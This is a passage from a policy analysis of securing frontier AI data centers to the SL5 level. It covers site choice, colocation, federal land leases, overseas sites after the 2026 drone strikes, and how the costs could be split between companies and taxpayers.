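Operators choose sites mainly for power, fiber, water, quick permits and nearby engineers. The US government used a similar list when it first set out to lease land for AI. In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the defense and energy departments ten criteria for choosing sites, including suitable terrain, nearby high-voltage lines, fast telecommunications and willing communities. The only criterion about security was that a data center shouldn't compromise some other national security concern, and none covered how easily an operator could defend the site.

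A security mandate would make five other features valuable:

| Site feature | What it provides | Conflict with what operators already want |
|---|---|---|
| Space around the building | Room for fences and controlled areas, so guards can detect an intruder early | Land near cities and engineers is expensive |
| Control of neighboring land | Nobody can rent the building next door and listen | Neighbors may not sell |
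| Fast armed response | A way to meet a 5-minute alarm limit | Sites with cheap land are often far from police |
| Vetted local labor | Technicians, guards and escorts | Small towns have few candidates |
| Distance from hostile observers | Weaker leaked signals, and fewer chances to watch staff and deliveries | Remote sites may lack fiber and housing |

Space is probably the cheapest of the five. If a 1 GW campus fills one square mile and its owner wants an empty half-mile strip on every side, the strip would cover three square miles, or 1,920 acres. At an assumed $20,000 an acre, it would cost $38 million, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost to build and equip the facility. At $1 million an acre, which is closer to land prices in a busy data center district, it would cost $1.9 billion.

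Extra distance might also save money on shielding. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving the nearest possible listener from 50 meters away to 500 meters cuts it by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels. The SL5 draft requires 100 decibels of shielded racks, so land can't replace the racks. But Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strictly the emissions rules should apply to red zones. If a wide buffer let an operator leave out the room's shielding, the Army Corps of Engineers' cost factors imply a saving of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion per GW, far more than rural land would cost.

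Police response times need not decide where a facility goes, because an operator can keep two of its own responders on duty for about $1 million a year. Staffing problems are harder to solve with money. A large campus needs a few hundred permanent staff, and some states make it harder to monitor them. The SL5 draft names privacy laws in California and Illinois as a possible obstacle, and many of the industry's engineers are in California.

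Researchers don't have to live near the campus, though. The draft lets the protected network extend over encrypted links to offices elsewhere, as long as those offices are red zones too. Brookings points out that training is also far less tied to a location than serving customers, who get faster answers from nearby computers. So the facilities that most need SL5 are among the easiest to build in remote places.

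### One large campus or several sites

The SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to "a single physical facility" but doesn't define the phrase. Regulators could take it to mean one building, which would limit training runs to what the largest building can hold, or one campus, which would let an enclave cover several buildings joined by protected cable. The draft mentions encrypted connections between buildings, which fits the campus reading, but it leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

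Either way, a developer can't join two enclaves at different sites into one large computer. It may set up several enclaves, but they can't connect directly over a network, and anything too large for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. This mainly affects training, because groups of chips that train one model together regularly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. If the cap is set so that stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take a year, sending a single 1-terabyte update would also take a year.

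A courier could carry the same update in a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train a model by reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and exchange updates this way once a day. But if one training step takes 10 seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. Even a method that let sites train independently for 500 steps would need an exchange every 83 minutes. The draft acknowledges that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule.

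Scarce power, by contrast, favors splitting computing across several sites. Suppose a developer wants 1.8 GW and can get it either on one campus in five years or at three 600 MW sites in two years. The extra security would hardly affect the choice, because two more heavy guard forces would cost $30 million a year, or 0.2% of the yearly cost of owning and running 1.8 GW. But a training run that would take three months on the full 1.8 GW would take about nine months at one of the smaller sites. A developer that planned to use most of its computing to run models, or to train several smaller ones, would lose much less by splitting it up. It would still need a copy of the weights at every site that used them, which would give thieves more places to try to steal them.

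The risk of sabotage is a reason to prefer several sites. The SL5 draft is meant to keep models available as well as secret, and one campus with one set of electrical transformers is easier to disable than three campuses. A government therefore has to decide whether theft or sabotage matters more before it can say which layout is safer. It could also reconsider the rule that confines training to one site. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether two encryption devices in series can protect a long-distance link against a state. If they can, the case for the rule would be much weaker.

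### Private campuses and shared buildings

Operators have four main choices of where to build:

| Choice | Who controls the surroundings | Main attraction | Main security problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New private campus | The operator, if it buys enough land | Freedom to design security in from the start | The operator has to supply every layer itself |
| Federal land | The government and its leaseholders | Space and existing infrastructure | Other work on the site, and unclear security terms |
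| Shared colocation building | The landlord | The building may already have power | Other companies' staff and equipment nearby |
| Site abroad | The host country and the local owner | Power, subsidies or fast permits | Foreign laws, foreign staff and possible attack |

A new private campus fits the SL5 draft best, if the operator can get permission to build it. Brookings reports that some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing. Residents object to the electricity, water and land these projects use, and to how few permanent jobs they bring. A buffer of several square miles would take more land but add only a few dozen guard jobs.

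Colocation fits the draft's requirements worst because a tenant controls only its own rooms. The landlord decides who comes through the gate and the loading dock, and technicians working for other tenants may pass within a few meters of the red zone's wall. The draft doesn't forbid colocation, though. Areas with no network path to the protected models may share a facility with a red zone, and colocation companies took part in the task force's technical work.

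Tenants also tend to share power, cooling and fire suppression. Someone who interfered with those systems could stop a training run without entering the red zone, and the draft doesn't specify how far red zones need to be isolated from shared infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that the networks linking AI chips lack points where an operator can inspect traffic, so if companies share a cluster of chips as well as a building, data leaking from one to another would be hard to notice.

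Renting an entire building, with its own gate and power equipment, would remove most of these risks. But the tenant would lose much of the saving from sharing and would still need the landlord's permission to build enclosures and shielding.

### Federal land

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns large sites that it built for nuclear weapons work, and some of them look well suited to a hardened campus. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, for example, covers 310 square miles. However, the best public comparison of these sites does not measure how well they would suit such a campus.

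RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assesses 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants to find where the United States could supply enough energy for very large AI facilities by 2030. It rates each site on five groups of characteristics: energy supply, the wider energy system, other infrastructure, the environment, and governance and community. Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest ranked were the private Stargate site in Texas, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, also in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes parts for nuclear weapons.

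Security isn't one of the five groups, so a high rank isn't evidence that a site could reach SL5. Two of the top three sites are weapons facilities, which is encouraging because their existing work needs strong protection. But a data center next door would benefit only if the government shared its guards, fences or vetting, and a lease might not include any of those.

*Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that DOE put security first when choosing sites and develop controls that go beyond commercial standards. It also suggests that companies building on DOE land could work with the department on security research. Anthropic has also asked for the option of using federal land, but in cases where it would help with permits.

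The clearest security obligation in the federal programs was an early one, in Biden's order. It would have required companies leasing Energy or Defense Department land to pay the full cost of their facilities and strengthen lab security, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. The order defined lab security to include physical and cyber threats to a data center's operation and to the information inside it. In July 2025 President Trump revoked the order and replaced it with one on faster permits, the National Law Review reported. The revocation also ended the order's instruction to the Defense Department to find at least three sites on its own land.

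DOE continued leasing under its own program. In April 2025 it had named 16 possible sites, aiming to have data centers running by the end of 2027, as Hill reported in *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* DOE then moved to seek private developers for four sites, including Savannah River. NEI Magazine's *Savannah River seeks AI developers* lists the announced criteria for that site as technological readiness, financial viability, and plans for meeting regulatory and permitting requirements. Security isn't among them, though it may appear in the full solicitation.

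Developers were selected for two projects in July 2026. One is at Savannah River, where the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that this isn't a final award and that any lease depends on safety and security evaluations. The agency, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, does not explain what the security evaluation involves. It could concern the weapons site's safety more than the data center's.

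The other project is at Paducah, Kentucky, a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8 GW campus there, with more than $100 billion in private funding and completion expected in 2031. The announcement covers jobs, gas turbines and batteries but gives no security conditions. If DOE did require SL5 construction, hardening 1.8 GW would cost about $6.5 billion by the middle estimate, or at most 6.5% of the private funding.

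Paducah also has practical drawbacks as a secure site. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) reports that DOE expects the nuclear cleanup to last until 2065, so demolition and groundwater crews will work on the same 3,550 acres for decades. When the project was announced, Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants. If it designs the buildings before a tenant signs, the tenant may arrive too late to ask for shielding to protect its model weights.

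DOE could still influence how these sites are developed. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, a RAND paper (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain et al., 2025), rated the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio as having medium potential, which DOE investment could raise to high. DOE announced a data center project there in March 2026. Security conditions are easiest to add while a lease is still being negotiated, as it is at Savannah River.

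### Sites abroad and the Gulf strikes

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from fire suppression. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

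The physical measures in the SL5 draft would have done little to prevent this. Soundproof walls and radio shielding prevent eavesdropping, and interlocking doors keep intruders out. Buying more land doesn't help much either, since drones can fly over it. Protection from drones requires reinforced or underground buildings, jamming equipment or air defenses. Brookings warns that these defenses are costly and may not hold up against a long campaign with cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply outside the fence.

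Brookings sees three other dangers in putting frontier compute facilities abroad. The site may attract spies, thieves and saboteurs because so much of value is in one place. The host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how the facility operates, and even close allies can have different interests from the United States. The host also gains leverage in any later dispute, because the owner can't easily move a data center.

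These dangers vary with the host, the owner and the type of work. A Norwegian site that a US hyperscaler owns and uses to serve customers poses very different dangers from a Gulf site that trains a developer's best model and is partly owned by local investors. The Brookings paper, which received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, sets out questions for nine months of further research. It doesn't conclude that companies should keep their facilities at home, or estimate how many would move abroad.

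### Would a strict mandate push construction overseas?

No published study appears to have tested whether security rules drive data centers abroad, so the argument that they do rests on cost comparisons. The middle estimate for hardening the building of a 100 MW facility is $360 million. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, losing typical state tax incentives would cost slightly less than that, and a doubling of the electricity price would cost more. Hardening costs enough to decide between two otherwise similar sites, but not enough to justify opening a year later somewhere else.

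SL5 could cost much more than the building work alone. Encryption reduced output by 12% in one measured training task. If it did the same to all of a 1 GW facility's computing, the lost output would be worth about $1 billion a year. Adding $470 million a year for the hardened building brings the total to roughly $1.5 billion, or 17% of the cost of owning and running the facility. An operator that could avoid this entire cost by moving abroad would have a strong reason to consider doing so.

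A developer that built abroad to avoid the mandate would lose some of the saving, because it would still want to protect its weights from theft, and a site in a tense region needs defenses that a site in Texas doesn't. The United States also has one of the fastest times to power in the world, according to Brookings. CNAS attributes the incentive to build abroad to energy shortages and slow permits, so a mandate that came with quicker permits might leave building abroad about as attractive as it was before.

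Serving customers is the work most likely to move overseas, because an SL5 network can't serve the public and some of this work is already done abroad, close to its users. A mandate limited to training and research facilities would give operators much less reason to move.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that operators wouldn't necessarily escape the rules by moving abroad. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips and could refuse a license unless the foreign site met the same security terms. An operator would then pay for SL5 whether it built in the US or abroad, and would choose between them based on power, taxes and speed.

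The reply works only where the government can enforce its conditions. A license condition has no effect in countries that don't need a license, or on chips already abroad. American inspectors would need the host's permission to visit, and a promise to keep outsiders away from the weights may conflict with the host's laws on access to data. Vetting would also be difficult, since Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet worked out what should count as equivalent screening for foreign citizens and offices. Some chips are also small enough to smuggle, and Brookings gives Nvidia's H100 and H200 as examples.

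A government could close some of these gaps by applying the mandate to developers instead of buildings. Any US company that trained a model above the threshold would then have to protect it to SL5 wherever it ran, including in countries that need no chip license. This mandate wouldn't cover foreign developers using chips outside US control, but neither would a purely domestic one.

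## Whether companies or the public should pay

A company that sets its own security budget will probably spend less than the public would want. That is a reason for governments to intervene, but it doesn't determine who should pay. The case for charging companies is strongest for protection up to about SL3, much of which a well-run business would want anyway, while public money is easiest to justify for measures required only at SL5.

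### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why market forces won't produce enough AI security. One is that companies suffer only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. The rest is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than whoever made the decision that caused it. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

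IAPS makes a similar argument and counts a company's competitors among the possible victims. It also reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone. Other companies might have used the information to check their own defenses, but OpenAI would have gained little by sharing it.

Companies can buy too little security when part of the harm from a theft falls on others, which is an externality. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a theft that would cost a company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. A $200 million measure that would prevent the theft saves the company $100 million in expected losses and everyone else $400 million. The measure is well worth its cost, but a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it.

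| Who pays the $200 million | Company's gain | Everyone else's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so there is no measure | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The company | −$100 million | $400 million | $300 million |
| Taxpayers | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| Half each | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |

The total gain is $300 million whoever pays. A government could order the company to buy the measure, or offer it slightly more than $100 million to do so voluntarily. The externality justifies either policy, and choosing between them requires a separate argument about fairness and incentives.

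Nevo's other reason is competition, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company may be less willing to invest in security if it believes its peers aren't doing so.

Competition can keep a company from buying a security measure that would pay for itself. Suppose the $200 million measure prevents $250 million of a company's own losses, but if only one company buys it, that company releases its next model late and loses $150 million in profit to its rival. The table shows the company's result in each case.

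| | Rival buys | Rival doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Company buys** | Gains $50 million | Loses $100 million |
| **Company doesn't buy** | Gains $150 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by not buying the measure. The rival faces the same choice, so neither buys and both miss a gain of $50 million. A mandate that covered both would leave each better off without a subsidy. Competition is therefore a good argument for a mandate but not for public money, as long as the mandate covers the main rivals. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers in China may not face similarly strict rules. A company under the mandate would lose $100 million against an exempt rival, just as if it had bought the measure alone.

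Some evidence suggests that companies plan to spend too little. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI made no concrete security commitments for comparable models. Mitch and colleagues report that former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to security, but also present the opposing argument that these companies want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and have the money and expertise to do it.

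None of this evidence shows how much harm more spending would prevent. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to society, so any estimate is largely a guess. The hardened building and lost computing at a 1 GW facility could cost about $1.5 billion a year. To justify that cost, SL5 would have to prevent at least as much expected harm each year, for example by cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points.

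The protection is also unlikely to work perfectly. IAPS observes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. The $200 million measure in the first example would cost society more than it saved if it prevented less than 40% of the $500 million expected loss.

### The case for charging companies

AI companies train the models whose weights might be stolen, and they hope to profit from them. They also have a lot of money to spend. An op-ed in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that data center developers and their financial backers must make cybersecurity a priority. It cites a finding by Moody's, the credit rating agency, that data center investment by six large US cloud providers approached $400 billion in a single year. At the middle estimate, hardening 10 GW of buildings would cost $36 billion, or 9% of that.

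There is a precedent in the chemical industry. As Mitch and colleagues describe, a federal program required high-risk chemical facilities to meet 18 security standards, partly because more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of one. The facilities were responsible for complying, even though most of the people at risk were outsiders. (The government's authority to enforce the program expired in 2023.)

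The better argument for charging companies is that a company that pays for security will consider that cost when deciding what to build. Suppose a developer can train a very capable model that needs SL5, or a smaller one that needs only SL3. The larger model would earn $1.2 billion a year more, but protecting it would cost $1.5 billion a year more. The developer will train the smaller model if it has to pay for security. If taxpayers pay, it will train the larger one, and society will spend an extra $1.5 billion a year to gain $1.2 billion.

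Companies that pay for security also have a reason to reduce its cost. For example, moving most of the work out of the weight enclaves could cut the loss from encryption by three-quarters, but a developer that expected the government to reimburse the loss would have little reason to do so.

The counterargument is that AI may have benefits that companies can't charge for. If the larger model also led to medical research worth $500 million a year to people who never paid the developer, training it would produce a net gain of $200 million for society. Making the developer pay for all the security would then prevent a worthwhile project. This argument is sound in principle, but it is a reason to reward the useful research itself. A security subsidy would give the most money to the models that are most expensive to protect, which aren't necessarily the most useful.

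### The case for charging taxpayers

Defense against foreign states is a standard example of a public good, meaning one person's protection doesn't use up anyone else's, and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. A hardened data center that keeps a hostile government from getting a model that could help it attack other countries protects even people who have never used the developer's products. The government can use taxes to collect part of the cost from these people, whom the developer has no way to bill.

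The US government also wants these facilities for its own reasons. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the 2025 AI Action Plan declared data center construction a national security imperative. ARI (2026), a US policy group, argues for protecting the AI sector as a whole through a critical infrastructure designation, more coordination and information sharing, and more research on infrastructure security. Much of that would benefit every company, so no single company has a good reason to pay for it.

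Nuclear power provides a precedent for dividing responsibility for security between companies and the government. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), doesn't require applicants for a reactor license to include design features specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. But *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites* (2023), in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), still requires each licensee to provide physical protection against sabotage, theft of nuclear material, or both.

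The NRC considers what private security forces "should reasonably have to defend against" when it decides how strong an attack nuclear plants must prepare for. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, challenged this approach in court, arguing that the required protection shouldn't depend on what a private force can handle. It also criticized the commission for refusing to address attacks from the air. The objection matters for AI data centers too, because they would have no defense against attacks beyond the companies' responsibility unless the government provided it.

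An SL5 mandate would require AI companies to prepare for the kind of enemy that reactor designers do not have to consider under the 1967 rule. This is a reasonable argument for public help, though neither nuclear rule covers who should pay for the government's part.

One flaw in the comparison with nuclear plants is that states steal data in peacetime, whereas a foreign attack on a US reactor would be an act of war, which the armed forces exist partly to deter. Most of the defenses against data theft also have to be inside the company's own buildings and networks. Taxpayers could pay for shielding and vetting, but the company would still have to install the shielding and manage the staff. Air defense is different because companies can't legally or practically do most of it themselves. A government would probably have to provide the protection, as well as pay for it, against attacks like the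 March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers, which Brookings describes.

Another argument for public funding is that SL5 may be more security than any business needs. Few commercial customers would accept the restrictions of RAND's secure inference facilities, for example. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 in case AI becomes strategically important, and thinks a highly secure AI data center is unlikely without government support.

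A company would undervalue that option. Preparing a 100 MW facility saves its owner money on average only if the chance of needing SL5 is at least 24%. At a 10% chance, the $360 million of preparation costs $210 million more than the company expects to save, so it won't prepare. If being ready sooner is worth more than $210 million to the rest of the country, it makes sense for the government to pay the difference.

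The usual objection to public funding is that governments can make companies pay for public goods. Clean air is a public good, for example, and governments make factories pay for their own filters. SL5 also benefits the company itself by keeping its valuable model weights from competitors.

A more practical objection is that subsidies may pay for security that companies would have bought anyway:

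public cost per extra dollar of security = subsidy ÷ security that the company would not otherwise have bought

Suppose a mandate requires a company to spend $500 million on security, and the government reimburses all of it. If the company had already planned to spend $300 million of that, taxpayers pay $2.50 for each extra dollar of security. If it had planned to spend $50 million, taxpayers pay about $1.11. Companies that expect a subsidy might also put off security they need now, which would increase the waste.

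The problem of subsidizing security that companies would buy anyway is much larger at SL3, where good operators already buy many of the measures. Few companies would install radio shielding or emissions-grade power conditioning without a mandate, so a subsidy limited to those measures would mostly pay for added security. Public money also seems easier to justify for the building than for the computing lost to encryption, because developers have more control over that loss and should have a reason to reduce it.

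### How the cost moves after the bill arrives

The company legally required to pay for security may not be the one that bears the cost once prices, wages and profits have adjusted. Economists call this final division of the cost its incidence. There seem to be no published estimates of incidence for AI data center security, so the examples here apply standard economic reasoning to invented market conditions.

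In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%:

customers' share of a cost = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

The party that can more easily walk away from a deal pays a smaller share of the cost. The table applies the formula to the middle estimate of $470 million a year for hardening a 1 GW facility's building.

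| Situation | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Customers pay | Owners pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the mandate, when the data centers already exist | 0.25 | 1 | $94 million (20%) | $376 million (80%) |
| Years later, when investors can decide not to build more | 4 | 1 | $376 million (80%) | $94 million (20%) |
| Years later, but with exempt rivals that customers can switch to | 4 | 4 | $235 million (50%) | $235 million (50%) |

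At first, most of the cost falls on shareholders, because an operator can't do much with a finished data center except rent it out. Over time, investors will build new facilities only if they expect a good enough return, so fewer open and prices rise. Competition from exempt rivals limits the increase. The formula is a rough guide for an industry with a few very large sellers, which may pass on more or less of the cost than it predicts.

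The cost can pass through several companies before it reaches a customer. If an operator passes on 80% to the AI developer that rents its chips, and the developer passes on 80% of that, customers pay 64%, or about $300 million of the $470 million. The operator pays $94 million and the developer about $75 million. Lower demand might also force chip makers or landowners to cut their prices, which would shift part of the cost to them.

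Contracts determine how quickly this happens. Suppose a neocloud has three years left on a fixed-price contract for a 100 MW facility, and hardening costs it $47 million a year. If the contract doesn't let the neocloud raise its price when the law changes, it absorbs $141 million before it can negotiate a new contract. A hyperscaler that trains its own models in its own buildings has no such contract, so its shareholders bear the cost until it can charge more for its products.

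The type of cost also matters. Once a company has paid for a shielded wall, the expense gives it no reason to cut current output. But encryption reduces the amount of computing for sale. If every operator lost 12% of its output and demand elasticity were 1, prices would rise by about 14%. Customers would pay the same total for less computing, so operators would lose no revenue.

The work at an SL5 facility is mostly internal training and research, so there may be no outside customer to charge for the security. The developer would have to recover the cost later through the price of the models it sells, which would be difficult if foreign companies offered similar models without the same expense.

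Taxpayers can end up paying part of the cost of security even when the law requires companies to pay for it. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that deducts $200 million of security spending eventually saves $42 million in tax. Agencies that buy AI services may also pay higher prices. A subsidy paid to a data center owner can likewise end up benefiting its tenants or suppliers. The choice of who pays initially therefore matters most in the first few years and in determining who has a reason to keep costs down.

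### RAND's four ways to improve security

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to get AI developers to adopt better security, using US security rules in other industries, a literature review, and 17 interviews. RAND's original table rates how well each approach minimizes the burden on industry, so the last column here reverses those ratings to show the burden itself.

| Approach | How it works | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
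|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards | High | High |
| Condition of federal sales | Agencies use only models from authorized developers | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body sets standards and certifies members | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own security, with voluntary government help | Low | Low |

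These ratings are the researchers' judgments and don't measure cost. Mitch and colleagues state that public data on security in the regulated industries was too limited to show which system works best, and few of the people they interviewed worked at AI companies at the time. Some ratings are also debatable. They rate industry certification as good at minimizing the burden in their summary, but as moderately burdensome in a later table.

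The mandate is rated high for security, but the version that Mitch and colleagues sketch doesn't require SL5. Its detailed rules correspond roughly to SL3, and its more flexible standards for the riskiest models to SL3 and SL4. Their version of the federal sales condition requires the equivalent of SL5, but only for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. An SL5 mandate for all frontier developers would be more burdensome than any option in the comparison.

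Experience in other industries partly supports the low security rating for self-regulation. The US electricity industry had voluntary reliability and security standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors.

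The choice of approach also affects who pays. Mitch and colleagues expect firms to bear the costs of both government-led systems. But if security is a condition of selling to the federal government, a developer can decline to sell, so agencies may have to offer prices that cover its extra security. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost without any formal subsidy. Members of an industry body would pay for their own compliance and probably for the body itself, but they could keep their costs down by writing standards that suit them. Under self-regulation, companies pay only for the security they choose to buy, and the public bears the harm that better security would have prevented.

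A mandate also needs penalties large enough to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rules. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines starting at $10 million, plus daily penalties of, for example, $5 million. They also suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%, which would be $400 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. If the same cap applied to an SL5 mandate that cost $1.5 billion a year per GW, the developer would save money by paying the fine. Their plan also lets the regulator suspend training, which would be a stronger threat because a 1 GW facility costs about $23 million a day to own and run even when idle.

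## How governments could share the cost

Governments can pay part of the security premium through grants or tax credits. They can also pay more for secure AI services, fund research, or lend their own experts. As of early October 2026, no US program appears to pay private companies to harden AI data centers to SL5. The closest proposals would have the Defense Department build or test secure facilities, and Congress may not fund them.

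### One $200 million premium, paid three ways

Suppose a mandate adds $200 million to the cost of a 100 MW facility. The table shows who pays if the company gets no help, a grant for half the added cost, or a tax credit for a quarter of it. The figures are for a profitable company that pays tax at 21% and eventually deducts whatever part of the added cost it bears.

| | No help | 50% grant | 25% tax credit |
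|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share before the deduction | $200 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Government's direct payment | $0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Tax the company saves through the deduction | $42 million | $21 million | $31.5 million |
| Company's final cost | $158 million | $79 million | $118.5 million |
| Taxpayers' final cost | $42 million | $121 million | $81.5 million |

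Which spending qualifies matters more than the percentage. Suppose the $200 million premium is part of a $500 million security bill, and the company had already planned to spend the other $300 million. A 25% credit on the full $500 million would cost the government $125 million, while a 50% grant on the premium alone would cost $100 million. A 50% grant on the full amount would cost $250 million and leave the company $50 million better off than with no mandate.

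Without a mandate, a small subsidy may add very little security. If a $200 million measure saves a company only $100 million, a 25% credit still leaves the company $50 million short, so it won't buy the measure. Many of the companies that did claim the credit would have bought the measure anyway.

### Grants, and what happened with telecom equipment

With a reimbursement grant, the company pays its builders and suppliers, sends the invoices to a government agency, and gets back an agreed share. The agency could hold back part of the money until the facility passes an inspection. In return, the company hardens the facility and, if the grant terms require it, gives the government the right to inspect it. The government doesn't own the facility.

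The United States has used this method to remove Chinese equipment from its phone and internet networks. A 2019 law told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment that posed a national security risk, mainly from the manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) describes how the money moves:

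1. A carrier estimates its costs, using either the FCC's catalog of price ranges or its own documented figures.
2. The FCC approves the estimate and sets aside money for it.
3. The carrier does the work and submits invoices.
4. Reviewers check that each expense is normal for such a replacement, compare it with alternatives, and look at whether the new equipment does more than the old.
5. The carrier files progress reports every 90 days and spending reports twice a year. If it breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, it has to repay everything it received.

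Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs. The Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2022) attributes the gap to Congress making more companies eligible, early estimates missing some reimbursable costs, and prices rising. The FCC at first allocated recipients about 39.5% of their approved costs.

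Congress authorized a $3.08 billion loan to fill the gap in December 2024, four years after the original appropriation. Carriers had finished 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). About 35% of recipients still reported trouble getting replacement equipment, so money wasn't the only obstacle. In September 2026, the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan, helped by a radio spectrum auction that drew $3.57 billion in winning bids. An AI security program would have no such asset to sell, so taxpayers would probably have to cover any shortfall.

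An AI program could easily have a larger funding gap than the telecom program, whose appropriation covered 38% of the cost. Estimates for hardening 10 GW of buildings range from $12 billion to $72 billion. If Congress budgeted for the low figure and the high one proved right, the money would cover a sixth of the cost. Partial funding would also work badly, because an enclosure with half its shielding protects very little. An agency short of money should therefore pay its full share at a few sites instead of a fraction of it at many.

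The FCC's controls on fraud look easier to copy. Reviewers found fewer than 0.1% of payments improper, and in early 2026 the average claim took about two weeks to review. But a payment counts as proper if it follows the rules, even if the carrier would have replaced the equipment without help. Price catalogs would work for doors, alarms and perhaps shielding, but not for chips that don't exist yet. Penalties would have to be larger than the $14,000 the FCC proposed for a company that refused to let inspectors in.

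No 2026 bill appears to offer comparable grants for AI data centers. The closest is the *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (Congress.wiki, 2026), which would authorize $100 million for facilities for simulating cyberattacks on the power grid. Only universities, colleges and national laboratories could apply.

The Commerce Department or Congress could also make security a condition of federal financial support for data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, notes that an executive order of July 2025 told the department to provide such support for qualifying projects.

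### Tax credits

With a tax credit, the company pays for the security measures, brings the facility into service, and subtracts part of the cost from its next tax bill. No agency has to choose among applicants or wait for a yearly appropriation, so many companies can use the credit soon after Congress passes it. But the cost to the government has no limit unless the law sets one, and tax officials aren't equipped to judge whether a room leaks radio signals. They would need a certificate from a security agency or an approved assessor.

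A tax credit also doesn't help a company that owes no tax, which may include a fast-growing neocloud with large debts. Congress could let such a company take the credit as cash or sell it to a profitable firm, but the buyer would normally pay less than the credit is worth and keep the difference, which is public money.

A current bill would make bonus depreciation for AI data centers depend on green-building certification, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. Congress could write a similar condition requiring SL3 or SL5 security.

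The threat of losing that tax benefit is probably too weak to get companies to meet SL5. Deducting $26 billion of servers and networking at once, instead of in equal parts over five years, is worth about $580 million at a 6% discount rate. Hardening the same 1 GW facility costs $3.6 billion at the middle estimate, so a company would do better to give up the benefit. The same condition might work for SL3, because a good operator would have less left to buy.

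Any new tax benefit would also meet political resistance. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, opposes subsidies for projects that shift costs onto communities and taxpayers, and promotes a bill on data center tax disclosure. A security credit would be easier to defend if companies had to publish how much they claimed.

### Charging users: electricity rates and airline tickets

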